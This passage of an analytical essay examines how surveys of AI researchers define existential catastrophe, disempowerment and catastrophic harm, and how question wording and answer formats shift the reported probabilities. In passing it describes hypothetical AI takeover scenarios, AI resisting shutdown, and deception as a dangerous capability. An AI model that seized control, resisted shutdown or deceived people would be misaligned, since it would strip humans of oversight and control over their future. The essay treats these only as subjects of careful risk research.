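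A more basic difficulty is that some categories describe how bad the harm is and others describe its cause. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus and kill a billion people would probably be counted under "malicious use". The paper lists one respondent's fear that AI's carbon footprint would worsen global warming "to the point society fails" under "environment". Karanam notes that few respondents who worried about misuse described a specific case. A reader can't tell how many were thinking of exam cheating and how many of a war.

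### What comes to mind first

Even with perfect coding, the answers would show which worries come to mind first, not which outcomes people consider possible. In the same survey, 8.8% named misinformation in the open question. When a separate question let respondents tick any of the listed ways AI might harm people's lives, Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% ticked misinformation and fake news. Most people who thought AI could do harm in this way therefore did not name it as their greatest worry, and the number who take existential risk seriously could likewise be much larger than the 3.4% who named it.

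Small changes to an open question can also bring different problems to mind. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly gave 906 Americans one of four wordings in September 2009. Asked to name the most important problem "facing the country today", 49% mentioned the economy or unemployment and 1% mentioned global warming or the environment. Asked to name the world's most serious future problem "if nothing is done to stop it", 10% mentioned the economy and 25% mentioned global warming or the environment. A telephone survey two months later found similar results, with mentions of global warming or the environment rising from 2% to 21%.

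"What one thing most worries you about AI?" is closer to the first of these wordings. The question sets no time frame, and a respondent who expects safety research to succeed has little reason to name extinction. Asking about the most serious harm AI will cause in the future if nobody prevents it would probably produce more answers about existential risk. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI researchers, though. Neither wording is correct, because they ask about different things.

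Open questions are still useful for finding out what people care about. *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* reports an experiment in which the answers to them did, on balance, reflect respondents' important concerns. The 3% is good evidence that few AI researchers in 2024 were most worried about extinction, even allowing for the related categories.

O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. This doesn't follow from the open question, and it is doubtful given that 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. (Unlike Field, the team deliberately left AGI undefined.) Even among those who agreed, only about 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Many researchers evidently expect very capable AI but worry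 more about other things.

Interviews a year later gave a very different impression. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the interviews were about this subject, so it was bound to come to mind, and the interviewees could consider several risks "most severe" without choosing one.

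Automating AI research could lead to a catastrophe but is not one itself. The interviewees generally expected AI agents to progress from assistants to autonomous developers, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Twenty researchers can therefore agree that automating AI research is among the gravest risks while fearing quite different outcomes.

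## Disputes over the definition of existential catastrophe

Specialists in the worst risks from AI usually call the outcome they fear an "existential catastrophe", roughly an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential through extinction or some other permanent loss. Four surveys, and the arguments that followed them, suggest that these specialists disagree about what the term covers, even though many of them use it every day.

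### How large a loss counts

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first gave the cause as too little technical research on AI safety, and the second as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

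Bensinger considered asking about "existential risk", but worried that some people would take it to mean extinction. The new wording moved the ambiguity to the word "drastically". When the results came out, a reader asked how large a loss counted as drastic. Bensinger replied that losing 10% of all the galaxies humanity could reach would clearly be an existential catastrophe. The reader thought that some people who care about the far future would call keeping 90% of its value a success.

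Another participant quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves "existential catastrophe" for events that destroy most of humanity's potential and leave very little. By that standard even a 40% loss doesn't count, which Bensinger found odd. Bensinger then checked the usage of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk", and decided it was closer to Ord's. Bensinger still preferred a lower threshold, but suggested a new name, "hyperastronomical catastrophe", for any loss of 5% or more.

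Bensinger had left "drastically" vague on purpose. People who think that a failure with advanced AI would nearly always cost 98% of the future's value or more have no need to choose between thresholds of 50% and 80%. Whether this is a good reason depends on what respondents expect. Let *L* be the share of the future's potential value that humanity loses, and let *t*ᵢ be the smallest loss that respondent *i* calls drastic. The answer is then

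*p*ᵢ(*L* ≥ *t*ᵢ)

One hypothetical respondent, A, sees a 20% chance of losing 98% of the future's value and otherwise expects no loss. Another, B, sees a 5% chance of losing 98%, a 15% chance of losing half and a 30% chance of losing a fifth.

| Smallest loss that counts as drastic | A's answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 5% |

The vague wording does not affect respondent A's answer, but it changes respondent B's by a factor of ten. If both happen to use a threshold of 40%, they appear to agree completely.

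The reader who had asked about "drastically" suggested asking people what share of the future's value they expect to be lost on average. The answer is 19.6% for A and 18.4% for B, so this question would also obscure the difference between them. A better suggestion from the discussion was to ask about several thresholds between 1% and 99%, although respondents' first answers might influence the later ones. Bensinger agreed that a number would have been nice to have.

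One respondent found the phrase confusing for a related reason. It could describe either the end of the world or a wonderful future that might have been far better. The respondent's answer of 20% was a compromise between the two readings.

Four others reported how their answers would change if they read a question differently:

| Point in doubt | Answer given | Answer on the other reading |
|---|---|---|
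| Does a disappointing future count if the only problem is that nobody built AI advanced enough to improve it? | 50% | 15% |
| Does harm count if the AI did what its deployers wanted? | 56% | 38% |
| Is human extinction "unintended" if the deployers didn't care what happened? | 96% | 85% |
| Do the safety researchers build the AI themselves, or only hand over a blueprint? | 15% | about 30% |

This is unusually direct evidence that interpretation matters, because each row compares answers from one person at one time, with the same beliefs. However, it comes from only four people, who presumably commented because the ambiguity mattered to them. Readers argued mostly about the size of the loss, but all four people's doubts were about its cause, so putting a number on "drastically" would not have resolved them.

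### A nuclear war that AI could have prevented

Another 2021 survey, on scenarios for existential catastrophe, defined the term. It went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 responded. It followed Bostrom in defining an existential catastrophe as either the early extinction of all intelligent life that began on Earth or a drastic and permanent loss of that life's chances of a good future. A catastrophe was "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently.

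The team said this included three kinds of case. AI might cause the catastrophe directly, or it might be a risk factor without which the catastrophe would not have happened. Humanity might also survive but fall permanently and drastically short of its potential because it used AI badly.

A reader pointed out a strange consequence of the general definition. Suppose that nobody has built AGI by 2050, and that a nuclear war that year is an existential catastrophe that an aligned AGI (one that acts as people want it to) would have prevented. The war does not closely resemble any of the listed cases, because AI did not start it and it would also have happened in a world without AI. But under the general definition, it is due to AI, because humanity could have avoided it by developing AI differently.

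The team replied that it had meant to include such cases, but agreed that it should have stated this in the instructions and that nobody could tell whether respondents had understood it. Respondents who relied on the examples would probably have left the war out. Applied strictly, the definition covers the war, as well as an asteroid or natural pandemic that a well-behaved AGI could have stopped.

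Another reader objected that the definition combined the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little, so an estimate of 10% could come from someone who wants to shut down AI research or someone who wants to fund more of it. The team answered that different decisions about AI would have avoided the catastrophe in both cases, and that the survey was not about remedies. This is a fair defence of the survey's purpose, but most people who read that experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe "due to AI" will not think of a war that happened because there was too little AI.

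The effect on the estimates was probably small, because a nuclear war would count only if it permanently ruined humanity's prospects, and most people in this field presumably consider that less likely than a catastrophe caused by AI. The low estimates are more puzzling. The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and the mean was 23%. Bensinger's question about AI not doing what its deployers intended had a median of 30%, even though it excluded deliberate misuse and so should have covered a narrower event.

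The surveys reached different people. Of those who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the scenarios survey. The MIRI group's median on this question was 70%, but the median among Bensinger's respondents who named a different employer was still 26%. One of the researchers behind the scenarios survey suspected that some people had read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction" despite the definition, and thought that "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely.

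The answer formats differed too. Bensinger left a blank for a number, while the scenarios survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. People may take such a list as a hint about which answers are normal, as Schwarz found with television viewers. Nobody gave the same people both versions, so we can't tell how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

The scenarios survey did measure what its respondents feared, and they were worried about quite different events even though they shared a definition. They assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and divided 100% among five scenarios and "other". The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five and 20% for "other". Individuals had stronger views than these similar medians suggest. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one person, and 77% of respondents gave 5% or less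 to at least one scenario.

### Measurable criteria

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to remove such ambiguity with numbers. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and making forecasts.

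An existential catastrophe in this project was either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse had to meet one of two conditions:

- The world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars.
- The human population stays below 1 million.

The condition had to begin before 2100 and last for at least a million years without a break. World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so these are extreme thresholds.

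The researchers first wanted a definition closer to Ord's. After interviews with experts, they still had no satisfactory way to decide whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" or the "destruction of humanity's longterm potential" had happened. Their advisers from the concerned side thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

The criteria are measurable only in principle, since scoring a forecast would mean waiting a million years. They are still useful because forecasters who read them should have much the same outcomes in mind.

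In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's project summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the project's definition of existential catastrophe captures only about a quarter of the catastrophe he expects from an AI takeover. This is because he expects AI systems that seize power to make the economy grow enormously and to keep some humans alive.

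In one of his examples, AI systems kill billions of people but leave the survivors with perhaps a billionth of all resources, which would still be enough to support a huge population. In another, AI systems win legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning almost everything, without killing large numbers of people. Humanity permanently loses control of its future in both examples. But the population stays far above 1 million, and output stays far above $1 trillion, so the economic criterion excludes these takeovers.

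Greenblatt's fraction greatly affects how a forecast should be read. Under the institute's definition, someone who accepts that fraction and sees a 40% chance of an existential takeover would report 10%. So would someone who sees a 10% chance of an existential takeover and expects every such takeover to end in extinction.

Greenblatt accepted that people might disagree about how bad a peaceful AI takeover would be, since everyone alive at the time could still live a full life. He suggested asking instead whether the AI systems in control would be able to kill or torture humans easily. But that would also cover AI systems that people had deliberately and wisely chosen as successors, so he added that the systems must be unintended successors or seriously misaligned. Forecasters would then have to judge what counts as "seriously", which would bring back much of the original difficulty. Greenblatt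 called it unfortunate that the definition has to be so complex.

The institute had tried to ask about takeover by asking when, if ever, participants would agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The median year was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Greenblatt asked whether this included a future in which humans rely on AI advisers that really serve their interests, and the researchers conceded that it could. Unlike the numerical criteria, which leave out takeovers that many people dread, the displacement question therefore includes futures that they might welcome. AI Impacts' phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" could cover Greenblatt's scenarios, but respondents have to decide for themselves which ones qualify.

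### The gap under different definitions

The institute also asked the concerned group and the sceptics for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of all humans within a five-year period before 2100. Forecasters can assess this outcome without judging humanity's potential, and it counts even if the survivors recover. If the two groups had disagreed mainly about what counts as a catastrophe, their forecasts should have been closer on this question.

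A separate survey of the participants covered a still wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI or its misuse: extinction, a fall in the human population to less than half its 2023 level, and average self-rated well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table gives each group's median.

| Outcome due to AI | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100, first forecast | 25% | 0.10% | 250 |
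| The same, final forecast | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of the wider set by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider set by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about experts in general. How the gap changes from one outcome to the next is more informative.

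Rosenberg and colleagues describe the two groups' forecasts of mass death as closer than their forecasts of existential catastrophe. The ratio between the forecasts is smaller, but the gap in percentage points grew from about 20 in the final forecasts of existential catastrophe to 31 for mass death. Changing the outcome multiplied the sceptics' median by about eight and the concerned group's by only 1.6. Many sceptics doubted that AI could reach people in remote places, or expected society to respond in time, so their answers depend heavily on whether the outcome leaves any survivors. This distinction explains little of the overall disagreement, because the groups' medians for mass death, 1% and 32%, are still very far apart.

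The 60% question is milder, but it doesn't include every case that the other definition covers. If AI caused a permanent collapse that killed most people over twenty years, the collapse could count as an existential catastrophe without meeting the five-year limit. Greenblatt's scenario of a peaceful takeover meets neither definition. He took the concerned group's 32% as a sign that they, unlike him, expect most takeovers to be deadly. If he is right, the institute's definition may have suited these participants better than it suits him.

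The wider set of outcomes narrows the ratio much further, partly because it includes harms that worry the sceptics more than they worry the concerned group. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that people misusing AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, while the concerned group gave 2%. For AI intentionally causing human extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned group's was 12%.

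The groups nearly agree on the probability of a disaster over a thousand years, but they differ on when it would happen. The concerned group's medians were 35% before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% for the rest of the period. The sceptics' were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. (The sceptics' figures add up to more than their overall median of 30% because medians of separate answers need not add up to the median of the total.) A question that left out the date could therefore make the two groups look alike, even though one considers a disaster this century much more likely than the other does.

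Careful wording also can't fully control what people imagine. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking how worried participants would be if an AI resisted shutdown. People who think AI is dangerous may picture a system that defies powerful governments, while sceptics may picture a harmless case that only technically qualifies. The two groups would seem to disagree about what the event means, even if they would react identically to a real incident. A better definition reduces this problem, but any definition broad enough to be useful covers both mild and serious cases.

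### Disempowerment in a survey from 2026

A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders again used a short phrase without defining it. Before a meeting on existential risk, its organisers asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

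The question doesn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would count too. Unlike AI Impacts' question, it also doesn't say that the disempowerment must be as severe as extinction. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, but they left respondents to interpret "disempowerment" themselves.

In their comments, these leaders used the word "disempowerment" in different ways. One would not apply it to a future in which humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another reserved it for futures in which few or none of humanity's values survive. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. A fourth wondered how much control most people have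 over what they do with their time even today.

Of the 59 leaders, 43 also wanted their field to devote more resources to the problem of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. As with AI Impacts' question, it is unclear whether such a state would count as disempowerment.

The median of 25% equals the concerned group's first forecast in 2023, but this is poor evidence that opinion has stayed the same. The 2023 question covered only catastrophes due to AI, and it did not count any future with a large population and a working economy as a catastrophe. A person who expects AI systems to take over peacefully and let everyone live in comfort could have answered close to zero in 2023 and 90% in 2026 without changing their mind.

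## Catastrophe defined by infrastructure collapse, financial loss or deaths

The AI safety leaders had to decide for themselves whether a permanent authoritarian state would count as disempowerment. A larger study from late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), explicitly counts "authoritarian lock-in" as catastrophic, along with more than a million deaths, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, and a loss of $100 billion. This definition is much more detailed than the wording of most AI surveys, but it covers such different outcomes that two experts who both see a 20% chance of catastrophe may have very different events in mind.

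### The question and the rubric

The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, ran a Delphi study, in which experts see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds and may revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. The experts rated 24 risks from AI, ranging from discrimination to weapons, but each rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

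An online summary by MIT FutureTech, the MIT group behind the study, describes the question. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each was to "occur from" a given risk between 2025 and 2030. They did this first assuming "business as usual", meaning no additional efforts to reduce risks from AI, and then assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to address the risks.

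A severity rubric, which is a table that defines each level separately for different kinds of harm, explained what the levels meant. It had ten columns: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights, democratic norms and privacy. Three of them are shortened here:

| Level | Infrastructure | Physical harm | Financial loss |
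|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Brief, local disruption | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | A city-wide power cut | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | Several towns lose services | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Regional to national collapse | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Continental to global collapse | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

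If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it by whichever harm reached the highest level. A failure that killed 50 people and cost $5 billion would be "severe" because of the financial loss, although the deaths alone would make it only "substantial".

### Ten ways to reach the top level

Because of this rule, an outcome is catastrophic if it reaches the top level in any one column. Let *H*₁ to *H*₁₀ be the ten top-level harms, and let *C* be a catastrophe. Then *C* is the event that at least one of them happens, and a consistent expert's probabilities must satisfy

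largest *P*(*H*ⱼ) ≤ *P*(*C*) ≤ *P*(*H*₁) + … + *P*(*H*₁₀)

Suppose an expert gives each of the ten harms a 2% chance. The probability of a catastrophe is 2% if the harms can only happen together, about 18% if they are independent, and 20% if no two can happen together. The expert can therefore consider each harm unlikely and, without contradiction, give a large probability of catastrophe.

This assumes that experts consider all ten columns. Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts may have focused on one kind of harm and neglected the others, for example because money is easy to count. Some written comments support this. One expert rated the risk of large-scale disinformation by "using the 'democratic norms' category", which seemed the most relevant. Another, rating the concentration of power, considered investors in AI start-ups that larger companies might force out of the market, and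 put their losses in the "severe" range.

The rubric therefore limits what experts can imagine, but two people who rate the same risk can still have different columns in mind, just as Field's respondents had different catastrophes in mind. Carlson and Yates found that people often judge "A or B" less likely than one of the two alone, so a long list of alternatives may raise estimates less than it should.

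### What a loss of $100 billion looks like

The rubric describes the top level of financial loss as "economic collapse to global economic collapse". But its $100 billion threshold is only about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, and several natural disasters have cost more without causing economic collapse. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and Hurricane Harvey in 2017 each caused about $125 billion of damage, and the earthquake and tsunami that hit Japan in 2011 cost more than $200 billion. All three would be catastrophic under the rubric, though none came close to its threshold for deaths. Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, Harvey about 100, and the Japanese disaster nearly 20,000.

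Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries at each level may not be equivalent. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The financial threshold of $100 billion also seems too low to match one million deaths. American regulators typically value preventing one death at $10 million or more. At that rate, $100 billion is equivalent to at most 10,000 deaths, which the rubric calls "severe".

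Experts also had to decide whether losses add up over the five years. In anonymous comments on fraud, cyberattacks and false information, one or more experts put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year, a number that is not in the rubric but equals $100 billion divided by five. On this reading, a catastrophe need not be a single event. They believed that scams and cyberattacks already cost more than that, so the catastrophe would be more or less guaranteed.

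Lost wages can add up in the same way. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic even if society were flourishing overall. The rubric doesn't specify whether to subtract the benefits of AI, or whether to compare its harms with those of the system it replaces.

The same expert asked which level to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, a range that no level covers. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion. After testing the survey on six people, the researchers raised that threshold to $100 billion, partly because cybercrime already costs more than $10 billion a year, but they left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion. They explain that a sixth level would have made the survey more demanding, but they could have extended "severe" to $100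 billion instead.

Some plausible AI disasters fall into this gap. NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack often described as the costliest in history, did about $10 billion of damage. An attack five times as costly would fit none of the financial levels, and an expert who counted it at the next level up would give a higher probability of catastrophe.

### National and continental collapse

The line between "severe" and "catastrophic" infrastructure damage depends on how many countries are affected. The rubric's examples of severe damage include a nationwide internet blackout, and its example of catastrophic damage is "multiple countries without power". The collapse of India's entire power grid would therefore be only "severe" in this column, even though India has about three times as many people as the European Union.

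However, damage in just two small countries could count as a catastrophe. On 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, in most places for less than a day. Fewer than a dozen people died, and estimates of the cost were a few billion euros. The deaths would be rated "substantial" and the cost "severe". Someone who relied on the word "continental" would probably rate the infrastructure damage "severe" too, but someone who relied on the example would rate it "catastrophic". They would then have to give the whole event the highest level.

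The rubric also has no minimum duration for a collapse. Duration may matter more than the number of countries, because hospitals, water pumps and telephone networks can run on backup power for a while. A ten-hour blackout mostly causes inconvenience and financial loss, but a ten-week blackout across the same area could kill a great many people.

Not all experts set the threshold for catastrophe where the rubric does. One wrote that catastrophic outcomes remain possible if fragile AI components support "critical national infrastructure" with nothing to fall back on. That expert may have expected enough deaths or losses to reach the top level in another column, or may have considered a national collapse catastrophic in itself. Another expert, rating fraud and manipulation, gave 5% to severe harm and treated infrastructure failure mainly as a cause of injury or death. This expert worried that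 an intruder could use AI tools to manipulate someone with privileged access to hospitals, the power grid or water systems, and that the disruption could seriously hurt people.

### Eighteen of 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues report at least a 10% probability of catastrophe for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophe, 2025–2030 | 95% interval |
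|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Competition between developers or countries | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, a system with the wrong goals, or an accident.

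The 21.5% is an average of the points experts gave to the top level. The study's interactive page, MIT's *Severity Rankings*, describes such figures as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". This is a mistake, because nobody had to choose a single level. An average of 21.5% could mean that every expert gave the top level about 21 points, or that a fifth of them were nearly certain of catastrophe and the rest thought it almost impossible. The experts disagreed sharply about how many points the top level deserved.

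The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how much it would change with a different rubric. Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes to the rubric's entries could move some risks across the 10% line, which they use only as a reference point. For false information, the interval already extends below 10%.

They also warn readers not to conclude that at least one of the 18 catastrophes is very likely. The categories overlap, so an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the first two rows. If each catastrophe had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But if the risks all led to the same few disasters, the overall probability might be little higher than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

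The overlap also comes from different views of what it means for harm to "occur from" a risk. One expert counted everything that a failure might lead to, and gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing between developers and to unsafe products, which are risks in their own right. Another tried to count each harm only once, arguing that a lack of transparency has no serious consequences in itself because other risks on the list cover its effects better.

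With pragmatic mitigations, the probability for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. Four other risks stayed above 10%: weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. The same people used the same rubric for both answers, so they probably meant the same thing by "catastrophic" each time, which makes the fall easier to interpret than either number alone. But the researchers deliberately kept their description of the mitigations short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

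### AI welfare, which no column covered

One of the 24 risks was the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. None of the ten columns mentioned harm to AI systems, so experts were told to use the column on human rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". It's hard to see how anyone could do this consistently, because the column's top level is the complete abolition of rights, and AI systems have no legal rights to abolish.

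The experts' comments show that they were rating different harms. One was almost certain that the risk amounted to nothing, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, their suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than that of all factory farming. Another thought that current systems very probably have no welfare to protect, and was mainly worried about harm to humans from bad decisions by people who believe they do. Several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question more than a view of how important the risk is.

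Saeri and colleagues therefore left AI welfare out of their main charts, and they warn that its low ratings do not mean experts consider it unimportant. They still include it when they claim that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations.

The rest of the rubric was flawed, but it gave experts something to refer to and argue about. Where the rubric had no suitable column, experts given the same instructions and five labels gave answers that the researchers couldn't interpret.

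### How a list of levels affects the answers

The answer format can also change the probability respondents assign to catastrophe, whatever the levels mean. People who are unsure tend to spread probability evenly over the options listed, so their answers depend on how the question divides up the possibilities. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, tested the effect on 603 Americans. Some estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, a wording that suggests two possibilities. Others estimated the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The event is the same, but the median estimate was about 24% with the first wording and 15% with the second.

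The study repeated earlier experiments and mostly confirmed their results, though the effects were generally smaller. A similar question about share prices showed no clear difference, and neither did a choice between a sure $10 and a bet worth $50. These experiments also used wording alone to suggest the possibilities, whereas the Delphi experts were shown five levels.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a weighted mixture of the support for an event and a prior belief. In a simple version, a person who would otherwise say *p* reports

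*r* = (1 − *λ*)*p* + *λ*/*M*

where *M* is the number of possibilities and *λ* is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. With five levels, the pull is towards 20%. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which proposes a different model of how people judge probabilities, also predicts a pull towards 1/*M*, and a stronger one for people who know less about the subject.

Nobody has measured *λ* for the Delphi experts, but the AI Impacts survey allows a rough guess. In 2023, AI researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean of 9% when they divided 100% among five options, and gave extinction or similar disempowerment a mean of 16.2% when they wrote a single number. With five options, the pull would be towards 20%. With a single number, there are two possibilities, so the pull would be towards 50%. If this difference explained the whole gap between the means, *λ* would be about 0.24.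 Other differences between the questions probably explain part of the gap, so 0.24 is likely an overestimate.

With *λ* at one quarter, an expert who would otherwise give a catastrophe no chance would report 5%, the same as the minimum in the claim that all 24 risks keep at least a 5% chance. A reported 10% would correspond to about 7% without the pull, so several of the 18 risks might drop below 10%. The highest estimates would hardly change, because a pull towards 20% cannot push anyone above 20%. Without the pull, the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities would become 22%.

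Becker, Duersch and Eife used the same answer format as the Delphi study in an experiment for *Measuring Inflation Expectations* (2023). They asked about 1,300 Americans to divide 100% among ranges of inflation over the next year. The average forecast was 5.56% among people who saw the usual ranges, centred on zero, −0.32% among those whose ranges were all 12 percentage points lower, and 8.15% among those whose ranges were all 12 points higher.

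The −0.32% is partly an artefact, because all positive inflation then fell into one open-ended range and the researchers had to assume how wide it was. But moving the ranges by only four points also changed the answers, with averages of 4.31% and 6.59%. In the journal version, Becker, Dürsch and Eife (2026) warn that such questions may give severely inaccurate estimates of what people expect.

If experts treat a list of levels the same way, some of them respond more to a level's position than to its definition. Raising the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion might then have lowered the estimates much less than it should have. The Delphi researchers could have checked this by giving a random half of the experts the original threshold. The effect might well be smaller among experts on AI risk, who have presumably thought harder about their subject than the average American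 has about inflation.

### No direct test of infrastructure collapse as a definition

None of these results show how many experts would agree that AI could cause a catastrophe if a survey defined the word as infrastructure collapse. No published expert survey appears to have given that definition to one group and left the word undefined for another.

The closest comparison in the Delphi study is a separate question in which all 272 experts were asked to name the three risks they were most concerned would cause harm over the next five years, with no definition of harm. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and also ranked near the top with the rubric. But overreliance on AI came eighth in this question and 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have had concerns that the rubric doesn't fully capture. However, the comparison cannot isolate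 the effect of the definition, because in this question experts chose risks instead of assigning probabilities, and their choices could fall outside their expertise.

Continental infrastructure collapse is one of the ten top-level harms, so consistent experts could not give it a higher probability than catastrophe as a whole. Based on the published averages, its average probability for dangerous capabilities should therefore be at most 21.5%, but it could be close to zero if nearly everyone was thinking of deaths or financial loss. National collapse has no such limit, because part of its probability belongs to the "severe" level.

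An average is also a poor guide to an agreement rate. Suppose experts count as agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible if they give it a probability above 10%. If every expert answered 21.5%, the average would be 21.5% and all of them would agree. If about 13% answered 100% and the rest answered 10%, the average would be about the same, but only that 13% would agree. The study's data are public, so anyone can count how many experts gave the top level more than 10 points, but the data don't show how many of those points were for infrastructure.

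Defining catastrophe could raise or lower agreement. In the invented example of 100 respondents, defining it as infrastructure collapse raised agreement from 40% to 100%, because the other 60 had pictured something less likely. The Delphi comments show how agreement could fall instead. An expert who thinks of $100 billion in fraud may consider a catastrophe almost certain but a continental blackout very unlikely, and would stop agreeing if the question asked only about the blackout. If a survey included both kinds of expert, the changes could largely cancel out, as they did in Conrad and Schober's household survey.

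Researchers could directly test the effect of wording by asking one random group whether AI could plausibly cause "a catastrophe" by 2050, and another whether it could plausibly cause the loss of electricity, water and communications across at least one whole country for a month by then. Both groups would then describe what they had pictured and estimate its probability. Reliably detecting a rise in agreement from 40% to 50% would require about 390 people per group. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had enough respondents for six groups of that size, so it could also have compared national with continental collapse, and a one-day power loss with a month-long one.

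## Catastrophe defined by a number of deaths

Researchers who define a catastrophe by its death toll avoid much of the trouble with the Delphi study's ten columns. All death tolls lie on one scale, so the events are always nested. Let *D* be the number of people whom AI kills by some date. The probability that respondent *i* gives to at least *d* deaths is then

*F*ᵢ(*d*) = *p*ᵢ(*D* ≥ *d*)

If a respondent is consistent, *F*ᵢ(*d*) stays level or falls as *d* rises. An answer about an undefined catastrophe is one point on this curve. The respondent's choice of *d* hardly affects the answer if the curve is nearly flat, but can change it a great deal if the curve is steep. Researchers can find out how steep the curve is by asking the same people about several death tolls.

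### Nuclear war and AI in a 2008 survey

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers to an informal survey of participants in a conference on global catastrophic risks, held in Oxford in July 2008. Participants gave their best guess at the chance that each of eight dangers would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100. The last column here divides the median for extinction by the median for at least a million deaths.

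| Danger, by 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 4% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 7% |
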